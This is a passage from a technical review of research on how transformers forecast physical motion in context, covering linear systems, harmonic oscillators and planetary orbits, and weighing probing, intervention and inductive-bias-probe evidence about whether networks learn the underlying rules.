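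It is also unclear whether the jumps show a failure to learn the motion. The complete path has 100 points, twice as many as a training sequence. From the 41st generated point onwards, the network's context is longer than any it had in training, and transformers often predict badly in that situation, whatever the data. Liu says only that the jumps appear over "longer generation horizons". Jumps before the 41st point would suggest a problem with learning the motion or with the network's response to its own small errors, but later jumps could be due to the length alone. Training on 100-point sequences would remove this ambiguity, and varying the speed would make the test harder to pass with a stored turn.

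### Several linear systems in one context

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used a more varied set of motions. They drew 40,000 matrices uniformly from all length-preserving 5 × 5 matrices, which need not commute. Such a matrix typically rotates two planes at unrelated speeds and either leaves the fifth direction unchanged or reverses it at every step. A path therefore seldom returns close to an earlier point within a few steps.

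Each training example interleaved pieces of up to 25 sequences in a context of 251 positions, with a label at the start of each piece. The labels were random, so the network had to learn from the context which label belonged to which sequence. When a label appeared again, its sequence resumed where it had stopped. The network had 12 layers and 2.4 million parameters.

Daniels and colleagues compared the network with the pseudoinverse predictor, which finds the smallest matrix that fits all the steps so far and applies it to the latest observation. Six observations determine the true matrix, so this predictor makes no errors from the seventh observation on. On a single uninterrupted sequence, the network at its best closely matched the predictor's errors on the early observations. After that, the network improved more slowly, and its median squared error was still about 0.0002 at the end of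 the context. Since the average squared length of a state is 1, a typical forecast missed by about 1.4% of a typical state's length.

This is much better evidence that the model estimates the rule than accuracy on a single steady wheel, because no earlier point is a good substitute for the next one. But the pseudoinverse forecast also combines earlier observations. It writes the latest state as a combination of earlier states, then combines their successors in the same proportions. Unlike copying or a local average, it solves for these proportions, so it can be exact even when no earlier state is close.

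The network's abilities developed at different times. Its forecasts for the first sequence in a context improved gradually. It learned to start afresh on a new sequence after about 2 million training examples. It learned to continue a resumed sequence from the first new observation well before it could predict that observation from the sequence's label. Recall from the label improved suddenly, after about 15 million examples when the context held one earlier sequence and about 25 million when it held five.

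The order is surprising because the label alone identifies the sequence, which is enough information for both forecasts. To find out what the network was using, Daniels and colleagues replaced the final label with that of another sequence in the context. The first forecast became wrong, but later forecasts were almost unaffected. They then made all the earlier sequences pass through the same state at the point of resumption, so the first new observation no longer revealed which one had resumed. With two earlier sequences, the squared error of the second forecast rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, although the label was still correct. The network mostly used the label for the first forecast and the observations for the rest.

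The separation was incomplete. Late in training, a label that belonged to none of the earlier sequences disrupted the later forecasts too, as if the network were treating the old sequence as new.

Daniels and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of internal connections that could make each forecast. Of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough for the first forecast and 40 for the second, and the two sets did not overlap. This supports the idea of two separate mechanisms, but the result comes from a single arrangement of test sequences and an earlier training run, whose matrices were not drawn from the uniform distribution.

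Retrieval in these experiments requires the network to find the right earlier sequence and apply that sequence's rule. The network cannot simply copy the sequence's next point, because that point is not in the context.

A rule estimated from the context can also be out of date. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), transformers forecast sequences of 40 states that switched from one stable linear system to another partway through. Every version's error jumped at the change. The version given information about the time of the change throughout the sequence recovered fastest and came close to a least-squares fit that treated the two parts separately. The other versions initially kept extrapolating the old system.

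## The harmonic oscillator: evidence that a transformer can compute the rule

A mass on a spring moves much like a point on a circle. The spring pulls the mass back towards its resting position with a force proportional to the distance, and friction slows it in proportion to its speed. Physicists call this system the harmonic oscillator:

x'' + 2γx' + ω²x = 0

Here x is the distance from the resting position, x' is the velocity v, and x'' is the acceleration. The natural frequency ω sets how fast the mass would swing without friction, and the damping γ sets how quickly friction stops it. An undamped mass returns to the same state every 2π/ω units of time. If we plot x against v/ω, its state moves around a circle, turning through the angle ωΔt between observations Δt apart. Copying, blending and curve fitting are therefore all possible, as with the Ferris wheel.

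Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, looked for the rule inside small transformers. Their study predates most of the work on this question, and later papers have examined its argument, especially the inference that a network uses a quantity because the quantity can be read from it.

They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and hidden sizes of 2 to 32, on 5,000 sequences of 65 observations. Each observation gave both position and velocity, which together are the oscillator's whole state. But the frequency and time step differed between sequences, so the networks had to infer from the context how the state changes in one step.

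The forecasts improved with longer context and stayed accurate at frequencies outside the training range. Neither result rules out copying, which also works at any frequency and improves with context. By a theorem of Dirichlet's, at least one of the previous 64 states lies within 0.1 radians of the next one on the circle, whatever the frequency and time step. Kantamneni and colleagues had to look at the activations to tell the methods apart.

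### Three ways to compute the next state

With the state written as s = (x, v), the equation becomes s' = As, where

A = [0, 1; −ω², −2γ]

and the semicolon separates the two rows. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard methods for moving such a system forward by one time step. Each relies on a different matrix, which they call its intermediate.

A linear multistep method combines several recent states and their rates of change, using fixed weights. A simple example is

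sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt(1.5sₙ − 0.5sₙ₋₁)

and the intermediate is AΔt. A Taylor expansion starts from the present state alone and adds higher derivatives:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt sₙ + (AΔt)²sₙ/2 + (AΔt)³sₙ/6 + …

The Taylor expansion's intermediates are powers of AΔt, and the study mainly looked for the cube. With infinitely many terms, the expansion becomes the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), and the forecast sₙ₊₁ = e^(AΔt)sₙ is exact for any step size.

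Take ω = 2, Δt = 0.25 and no damping, so that each step turns the state through 0.5 radians. Then

e^(AΔt) = [cos ωΔt, (sin ωΔt)/ω; −ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt] = [0.878, 0.240; −0.959, 0.878]

If the mass starts at rest at x = 1, the matrix gives x = 0.878 and v = −0.959 after one step. Applying it again gives x = 0.878 × 0.878 + 0.240 × (−0.959) = 0.540 and v = −1.683.

The next table compares the three methods from the same starting point, using this small step and a step of half a period. The Taylor expansion stops at the cubic term, and the multistep method is the one in the example above.

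| Method | x and v after 0.5 radians | x and v after half a period |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential (exact) | 0.878 and −0.959 | −1 and 0 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.875 and −0.958 | −3.93 and 4.05 |
| Linear multistep | 0.880 and −1.061 | 1 and −12.57 |

The time steps in the training data ran up to a full period, where the approximations are useless. Kantamneni and colleagues use this to explain why a network would learn the matrix exponential instead.

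### Four criteria, tried out on y = wx

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on a simpler task. A network receives pairs of numbers related by y = wx, where w is unknown but constant within a sequence, and has to predict y for a new x. An undamped oscillator's acceleration depends on its position in the same way, with w = −ω².

The obvious intermediate is w, but a network could do without it. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, it could compute x₂/x₁ and multiply the old answer y₁ by that ratio. The study therefore set four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

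1. A probe can read the intermediate off the network's activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some of the activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

Larger networks usually encoded w linearly, while smaller ones often did not encode it at all. For the fourth criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted the activations as a function of w and w², then replaced them with the fitted values for w = 0.5. Four of the 25 networks then produced the outputs expected for w = 0.5, five did so partially, and 16 did not. In networks that encoded w², some outputs matched w = −0.5 instead.

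Success on this test is hard to explain unless the network uses w, but failure is less informative because the fit may have missed how the network stores w. The third criterion is weaker than the fourth because it only shows a correlation. Kantamneni and colleagues still call it weak causal evidence, because they wouldn't expect a network to devote activations to a quantity it doesn't use.

### Results for the oscillator

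In each cell of the following table, the first number is for undamped oscillators and the second is for damped ones that still swing. The encoding and explanatory scores are the best R² values, and the intervention score is the share of the 25 networks that still did better than guessing the average after the replacement. The study gives no intervention scores for damped oscillators.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
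|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the intermediate | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Intervention success | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

For undamped oscillators, probes found all three intermediates, but the matrix exponential scored best on every criterion. Interventions with it also worked about ten times better. However, beating a guess is a weak test, because a network can still pass it after losing much of its accuracy.

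In a more specific test, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the activations in two networks with those for a different time step, to see whether the forecasts changed to match. The replacement worked best with the matrix exponential, even in the network whose activations the other two intermediates explained best. They conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, perhaps alongside other methods.

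### Does the evidence single out one method?

The three intermediates are closely related. Without damping, and with θ = ωΔt, they satisfy

(AΔt)³ = −θ² AΔt

e^(AΔt) = cos θ I + (sin θ / θ) AΔt

At θ = 0.5, the factor sin θ / θ is 0.959, so the off-diagonal entries of the exponential are only 4% smaller than those of AΔt. A probe that finds one of these matrices is therefore likely to find the others.

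In an earlier version of the paper, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by generating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probing them for the other two intermediates. The scores were close to those from the real networks, which supports their view that the other two are by-products.

The results support the claim that the networks estimate the one-step rule and apply it, but they don't show that the networks solve a differential equation, even though the name "matrix exponential" suggests this. For an oscillator, e^(AΔt) is the matrix W in sₙ₊₁ = W sₙ. A network can estimate W from the context without using ω, Δt or the differential equation, as the pseudoinverse predictor of Daniels and colleagues does for rotations. In the worked example, the mass starts at (1, 0), so the state after one step, (0.878, −0.959), is the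 first column of W. The state after two steps then determines the second column.

Even a perfect score on interventions may not identify a single algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For each of two incompatible algorithms, they found parts of the network that responded to every intervention as the algorithm predicted. Given this result, the "if and only if" in Kantamneni and colleagues' fourth criterion is too strong.

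### Copying and curve fitting were not among the candidates

Kantamneni and colleagues did not test any interpolation shortcut. They mention the formula for the whole undamped path,

xₖ = x₀ cos(kωΔt) + (v₀/ω) sin(kωΔt)

but set it aside as an unlikely method for a transformer. A network that fitted this curve would need ω and ωΔt, and these two numbers determine every entry of e^(AΔt). A probe might therefore find the matrix exponential in a network that fits curves.

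Copying is harder to reconcile with the interventions. The replacement activations contain only what can be computed from the intermediate, not the positions of earlier observations. A copied observation could still reach the output through other activations, but copying would not explain a forecast that adjusts to a time step absent from the context.

The damped experiments provide further evidence against both shortcuts. Copying does badly when the path shrinks, as on the shrinking circle. Each damped sequence had 32 observations, with time steps of at most a thirteenth of the natural period, so it covered no more than about two and a half swings. Networks trained only on damped oscillators that swing could also forecast overdamped ones, in which friction is so strong that the mass returns to rest without oscillating. An overdamped mass has no earlier swing to copy, and a fitted sine wave,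 even a decaying one, has the wrong shape. The governing rule has the same form in both cases, but γ is larger for the overdamped mass.

But the damped experiments also weaken the case for the matrix exponential. Its encoding score was only slightly higher than the multistep method's, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. With such small steps, an approximate local formula is accurate enough, so success on overdamped motion doesn't show which local calculation the networks used.

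Kantamneni and colleagues suggest three explanations for the low scores. The networks may use a method outside the three candidates. They may also need less precision as the motion dies away, and the encodings weakened as the context grew. Finally, damping gives the matrix four different entries instead of three, which may make it harder to encode. With γ = 0.2, the matrix in the worked example becomes [0.882, 0.228; −0.912, 0.790].

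### Energy: present but not necessarily used

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied a general language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than a small specialised network. They gave it 32 to 512 past positions of three masses joined by springs, written as text, and asked it to forecast the third mass's position while they supplied the true positions of the other two. Some activations correlated with the system's total energy, and the correlation was stronger when the context was longer. Activations that correlated more with energy also had more influence on the forecast, according to a gradient-based measure.

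This doesn't show that the model used the governing rule, because curve fitting also requires the amplitude, and the energy of a single undamped oscillator of mass 1 is ½ω² times the square of its amplitude.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether networks that predict the next state use energy to do so. They found the direction in the activations that encodes energy, replaced its value with one taken from a different state, and checked whether the forecast changed to match. One of their systems was a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, which obeys the equation of the undamped oscillator. A probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.99, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the forecast was 0.00.

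That is what one would expect from a network that multiplies the state by a matrix, since the multiplication conserves energy without calculating it. The test isn't conclusive, because the network may store energy in several directions and Liao and Cao changed only one. They also trained a new output on the same activations to report energy or a related quantity. This output did respond to the change, but that shows only that the new output uses the direction they changed.

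### When the frequency never changes

If the frequency and damping are always the same, a network can store the matrix in its parameters. In a follow-up to the one-step experiment, Ammar gave a one-layer attention model 40 time steps of context. After training, its attention layer contributed nothing to the output, and each forecast depended only on the current position and momentum. The model had become a linear regression, which is enough to learn the rule governing a single oscillator.

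A model needs past observations when each observation omits part of the state. Duthé and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on two masses connected by springs, whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. The model failed to reproduce the system's two frequencies when given three successive positions of one mass, but with four it reproduced both, at 4.1 and 9.5 Hz. The exact linear rule for one mass also requires four past positions.

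Ammar then varied the frequency between sequences. The one-layer model's forecasts became inaccurate after a few steps, and an eight-layer version did little better. The forecasts improved considerably once Ammar removed the causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones. A linear model trained to imitate the unmasked network soon diverged from it, so the network was no longer doing linear regression with fixed coefficients. Estimating a new matrix from each context would produce this result, but so would searching the context for a state to copy.

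## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without Newton's law

A planet repeats the same path, like an undamped mass on a spring, although gravity weakens with distance while a spring's pull grows. A geometric description of this motion and one based on force give the same forecasts. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary positions very accurately, but found that it could not readily learn to predict the gravitational force. Researchers disagree about what this failure shows.

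### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a point on the long axis away from the centre. Two numbers fix the shape: a, which is half the long axis, and the eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very thin ellipse. If the sun is at the origin and the planet's closest approach lies on the positive x-axis, the planet's position is

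x = a(cos E − e),  y = a√(1 − e²) sin E

The angle E grows with the time t since closest approach:

E − e sin E = 2πt/P

where P is the period. These formulas give the planet's position at any time, but they don't mention a cause.

Isaac Newton supplied one. The sun pulls the planet with a force Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Dividing by m₁ gives the acceleration. With q for the planet's position relative to the sun,

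q'' = −Gm₂ q/r³

A forecaster who uses this law starts from the present position and velocity and works forwards in short steps.

An orbit with a = 1, e = 0.5 and Gm₂ = 1 has a period of P = 2π. The planet starts at its closest approach, (0.5, 0), with a speed of 1.73. Kepler's formulas give its position at t = 0.2 as (0.425, 0.329). Newton's law gives (0.420, 0.346) in one step and (0.424, 0.333) in two steps half as long. The gap vanishes as the steps get shorter, because Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses for one planet and a fixed star.

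The two descriptions also need the same amount of information. Newton's requires two coordinates, two components of velocity and the value of Gm₂. Kepler's requires the ellipse's size, eccentricity and orientation, the period, the time of closest approach and the direction of travel. Anyone who has one set can calculate the other. The forecasts differ only when something, such as a second large planet, disturbs the orbit. Newton's law still holds once the extra pull is included, but the path is no longer an exact ellipse.

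Curve fitting can be much cruder than Kepler's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts Kepler's model, which has a few adjustable parameters, with a smooth curve drawn through recorded points on graphs of longitude and latitude against time.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. Stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass, and orbits had a semi-major axis (the a in Kepler's formulas) of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the sun). Half of the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months, with a token at the start to indicate which. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every path was an exact ellipse. Every training sequence was therefore as consistent with Kepler's description as with Newton's.

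Each coordinate ranged from −50 to 50 AU, divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The training set contained 20 billion tokens, with 1,000 positions per sequence. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from all the earlier ones.

The transformer's forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. This threshold is easier to reach than it looks, since repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998 relative to guessing the orbit's average position, judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. For forecasts one step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. For forecasts 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller. The comparison did not include a fitted ellipse or a position copied from an earlier orbit.

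Because each bin is 0.0143 AU wide, the force is hard to detect in a short stretch of context. With weekly observations, the sun's pull moves the Earth's next position about 0.0145 AU, or roughly one bin, away from the straight-line forecast 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁. For Neptune, which is 30 times as far from the sun, the shift is about a thousandth of a bin. To forecast an outer planet's position accurately, the network therefore has to combine many observations, whether it uses them to fit a path or to estimate the planet's present state.

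### The inductive bias probe

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned the state of a system should generalise from a few examples as if outputs depended on that state. They test this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task. For orbits, their inductive bias probe works as follows:

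1. Choose the state that the network should have learned. Here it consists of six numbers: the two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity.
2. Create 100 small data sets with 100 examples each. In each set, the output is a different linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each set.
4. Have every copy predict outputs for the same new inputs.
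5. For each pair of inputs, measure how close the predictions are, on average over the copies.
6. Repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence, and compare the results.

If m_D is the network after fine-tuning on data set D, the similarity score for two inputs is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

The score is 0 if the predictions always agree and negative otherwise. A network that generalised from the true state would make similar predictions for the same pairs as the oracle does. The orbit network instead often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

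One of the six numbers, the planet's mass, is an unfair requirement. It cancels out of the planet's acceleration, so it has almost no effect on the positions, and even a perfect Newtonian forecaster would not need it. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection with another experiment, in which they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses that circle their common centre. In that case, the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the bodies' distances from the centre, and the sum from their period and separation. The results were nearly the same, and they stayed poor in an easier version where fine-tuning included two labelled points from every test sequence.

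### Scores for a finite number of states

When a system has only a few states and the outputs are 0 or 1, two scores replace the comparison with the oracle. The score for respecting state (R-IB) is the share of cases in which two inputs with the same state get the same prediction. The score for distinguishing state (D-IB) is the share of cases in which two inputs with different states get different predictions.

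For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line. The inputs "stay" and "right, left" both end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. Each task assigns a 0 or a 1 to each position. Now imagine a network that takes any sequence containing "right" to end at position 2. After fine-tuning on the four possible tasks, it predicts:

| Correct labels for positions 1 and 2 | stay | right, left | right | right, stay |
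|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two pairs with the same state agree in 6 of 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. The four pairs with different states agree in 12 of 16, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked the position would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two different positions receive the same label by chance in half of the tasks. A network that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, which is why the probe uses both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is the best possible value for each.

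### The force test

The gravitational force is a more familiar function of the state. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. They scaled the vectors so that the longest in each orbit had length 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points.

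The oracle predicted the forces well, although it contained no law of gravity either. It only looked up the two labelled states closest to the current one and based its prediction on their forces. Interpolating between these training examples was enough, provided that the oracle had the right state.

A larger test used only the strength of the force, in 10,000 systems with one planet each. Fine-tuning covered 9,000 of them, plus two labelled points from each of the remaining 1,000. Since the masses stay constant within a system, those two labels reveal their effect, and only the dependence on distance remains to be learned. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. They ran it on five random samples, which they call galaxies:

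| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether. From the oracle's predictions, the search recovered m₁m₂/r² every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. If the network's predictions follow no short formula, the search will fit the quirks of each sample and return a different formula every time. The oracle's results show that the search can find a law when there is one. This supports the conclusion that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it is not evidence that the network had learned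 five other laws.

The experiment also included o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each received the positions from five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor too.

### Walks on a line and games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on two discrete problems. In one, a walker on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays, and cannot step off either end. In the other, the input is a sequence of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The trained networks' top predictions were legal moves in more than 99% of cases.

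Their scores on the probe were much lower. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an identical transformer that had no training on games before fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84.

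The transformer had learned more about the board than these scores measure. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to tell whether black or white had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the transformer without earlier training.

The networks tended to group states that allow the same next moves, and many of their errors fit this pattern. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing pairs of different Othello boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. The other four types of network showed the same tendency. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

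This grouping does little harm because the networks are trained to predict the next move, and positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves. A transformer can access the whole sequence at every step, so it only has to detect whether the walker is currently at an end. A recurrent network has to carry the position forwards in its memory, which may be why recurrent networks did better on this problem. Similarly, training on a planet's positions does little to make a network track the planet's mass, because the mass hardly affects those positions.

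### Why a network might fail the force test

Failure after fine-tuning shows that a network does not readily reuse what it learned for the new task, but not how it made its original forecasts. On a circle, the rule 2 cos θ xₜ − xₜ₋₁ gives the exact next position without calculating a force. A network that used this rule would still have to learn from the new examples how to turn its calculation into a force.

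A network that fits ellipses could still pass a test of whether it can predict the force. The Earth's orbit is so nearly circular that its distance from the sun varies by only about 3% and the force by about 7%. The force vector is therefore nearly the Earth's position vector, reversed and multiplied by a constant. Any network that can recover the Earth's coordinates can predict this force, however it forecasts the orbit. A poor result for the Earth suggests that the coordinates were hard to recover from the tokens. Liu and colleagues later attributed the missing force to both the tokens and the context length.

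Chance differences in pretraining can also affect how well a network generalises after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning on a new task involving angles, their accuracy on combinations of cities from different regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Chance could therefore explain why a single orbit network generalises badly.

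The same study supports the reasoning behind the inductive bias probe. When Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations throughout training, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Adding shuffled coordinates did not help. Poor generalisation is therefore some evidence of poor internal representations, though it doesn't show which forecasting method a model uses.

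The choice of fine-tuning task also matters. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) began with a network whose activations contained a recognisable world map, then introduced 100 invented cities through one task at a time. What the network learned about the new cities from angles carried over to its other tasks, but what it learned from distances did not, even though it had a map in both cases.

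A later experiment suggests that changing the original training can improve the force predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of about the same size on 100,000 single-planet orbits and fine-tuned it with 25 force vectors per orbit. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces averaged 0.34, where 1 means the right direction every time. The average rose to 0.54 for a network that predicted changes in position relative to the star and learned to predict how its own activations would change between time steps. Predictions at that level are still far from reliable, and the figure comes from a single training run.

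### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network did encode the force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the force was easier to read from the network than from its input.

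Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. The planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from the activations there, while the masses remained as readable as before. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun.

This explanation also weakens the comparison with the probe. The probe appears to have learned from a more varied set of 10,000 examples, so part of its advantage may come from better data. Fine-tuning only the last layer also lowered the correlation, to 0.65, and damage to the earlier layers can't explain that drop because they didn't change.

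The evidence that the network encodes Newton's law in particular is weaker than the correlation suggests. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's predictions was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. Another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. In a test on our solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the predicted strength for Uranus was off by about 70%. Fine-tuning did worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter.

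Vafa and colleagues had already given reasons not to rely on probes of internal representations. These representations are hard to interpret and may not reflect how a network behaves on new data. Researchers also disagree about how complex a probe may be before it starts to solve the task itself. The result can also depend on how researchers describe the state. In earlier work on Othello, probes gave different results when the board was labelled by colour than when it was labelled by whose turn it was. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because researchers only need to specify whether two inputs have the same state, or similar ones. It also tests large pretrained networks the way people use them in practice, by adapting them to new tasks.

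A probe may also recover the force from a network that doesn't use it to forecast. The acceleration depends only on the planet's position and Gm₂, and a network that fits ellipses can represent both. Liao and Cao's energy test gave much the same result for a simulated planetary system as for their electrical circuit. In the planetary system, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.80, but when they changed the encoded energy, the forecast did not change to match (a correlation of −0.02).

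Probes can also miss bad dynamics. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added noise to the transitions predicted by a perfect simulator of a pole balanced on a cart. The rollouts became less accurate, but a probe could still read the state perfectly.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, agrees that fine-tuning can alter what it is meant to measure, but separates whether information is present from where the network gets it. To find out where, she removes one source of information at a time from a trained network. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues did this to the orbit network to see whether its position forecasts would change as a result.

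## Planetary orbits: how context length selects an ellipse or a force

To find out why the orbit network had not learned Newton's force, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on continuous coordinates instead of position tokens, added noise to the context, and varied how many earlier positions the networks could use. Continuous coordinates and noise improved the forecasts. Context length determined whether probes recovered the orbit's shape or the force more accurately.

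### Coordinates as tokens

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. It represented each token by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that it learned during training. The embeddings started out random, so at first those for two neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which bins lie next to each other.

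Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the published network and recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. Since the bins cover 100 AU evenly, the typical error is about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit became four clumps, one for each quadrant, and most of the detail within each was lost.

They then trained small transformers on sine waves to see what such a map depends on. With D training tokens and V bins, the result was close to

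1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

For 10,000 tokens, the formula gives an R² of 0.99 with 128 bins but only 0.87 with 1,024. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. Increasing the embedding length beyond about eight hardly helped.

The formula describes networks with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, but it fails badly at the size of the original orbit network, which used 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens. It predicts a 1 − R² of about a ten-millionth there, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues also saw progress slow when they trained with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens. A shortage of data alone therefore doesn't explain the large network's poor map. Using fewer bins helped most, but it makes each bin wider, which limits the accuracy of the forecasts.

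Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", because a network needs the distance from the sun to calculate the force. But the probe tests only for a linear map, and the network's accurate forecasts show that it had much better information about position than an error of 11 AU suggests. Internò and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe recovered the force better than a linear one in the early layers of their copy of the network. The linear probe caught up in deeper layers and did best in block 9. Later layers may therefore turn a nonlinear map in the embeddings into a linear one. This counts against the stronger claim, in the conference version of Liu and colleagues' paper, that spatial smoothness is required for any world model.

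### Noise in the context

Continuous coordinates remove the need to learn a map, but they make rollouts less stable. With tokens, rounding each forecast to the nearest bin corrects small errors, and every forecast stays within a fixed range. Vafa and colleagues tried both and found that tokens worked better.

Liu and colleagues repaired the rollouts by adding random noise to the context during training:

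L = Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ + σεₜ, …, x₀ + σε₀)‖²

Each ε is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The target xₜ₊₁ stays exact, so the network learns to forecast the correct path from slightly wrong positions, as it must in a rollout once its own errors enter the context. *RAE-AR* (2026) uses the same remedy for another kind of model that generates its output step by step.

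In tests with 50 given positions and 50 generated ones, noise of about σ = 0.1 worked best. With the best σ, continuous coordinates performed better than tokens at every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could perform worse than the best token model when data were plentiful, which may explain the earlier preference for tokens.

Noise of this size also changes which forecasting method works best. In these data, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves about 0.2 between observations, and gravity shifts its next position by only about 0.04 from the straight-line forecast 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁. With noise of σ = 0.1, that forecast has a typical error of 0.22 in each coordinate, more than the planet moves between observations. When the context is long, noisy training therefore favours methods that combine many observations, such as curve fitting, as it did for the Ferris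 wheel.

### Two positions or a hundred

The main experiment used simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed sun, with GM = 1 (M is the sun's mass). The eccentricity e ranged from 0 to 0.8, the semi-major axis a from 0.5 to 2, and the orientation over the full circle. Each sequence started at the planet's closest approach and contained 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart.

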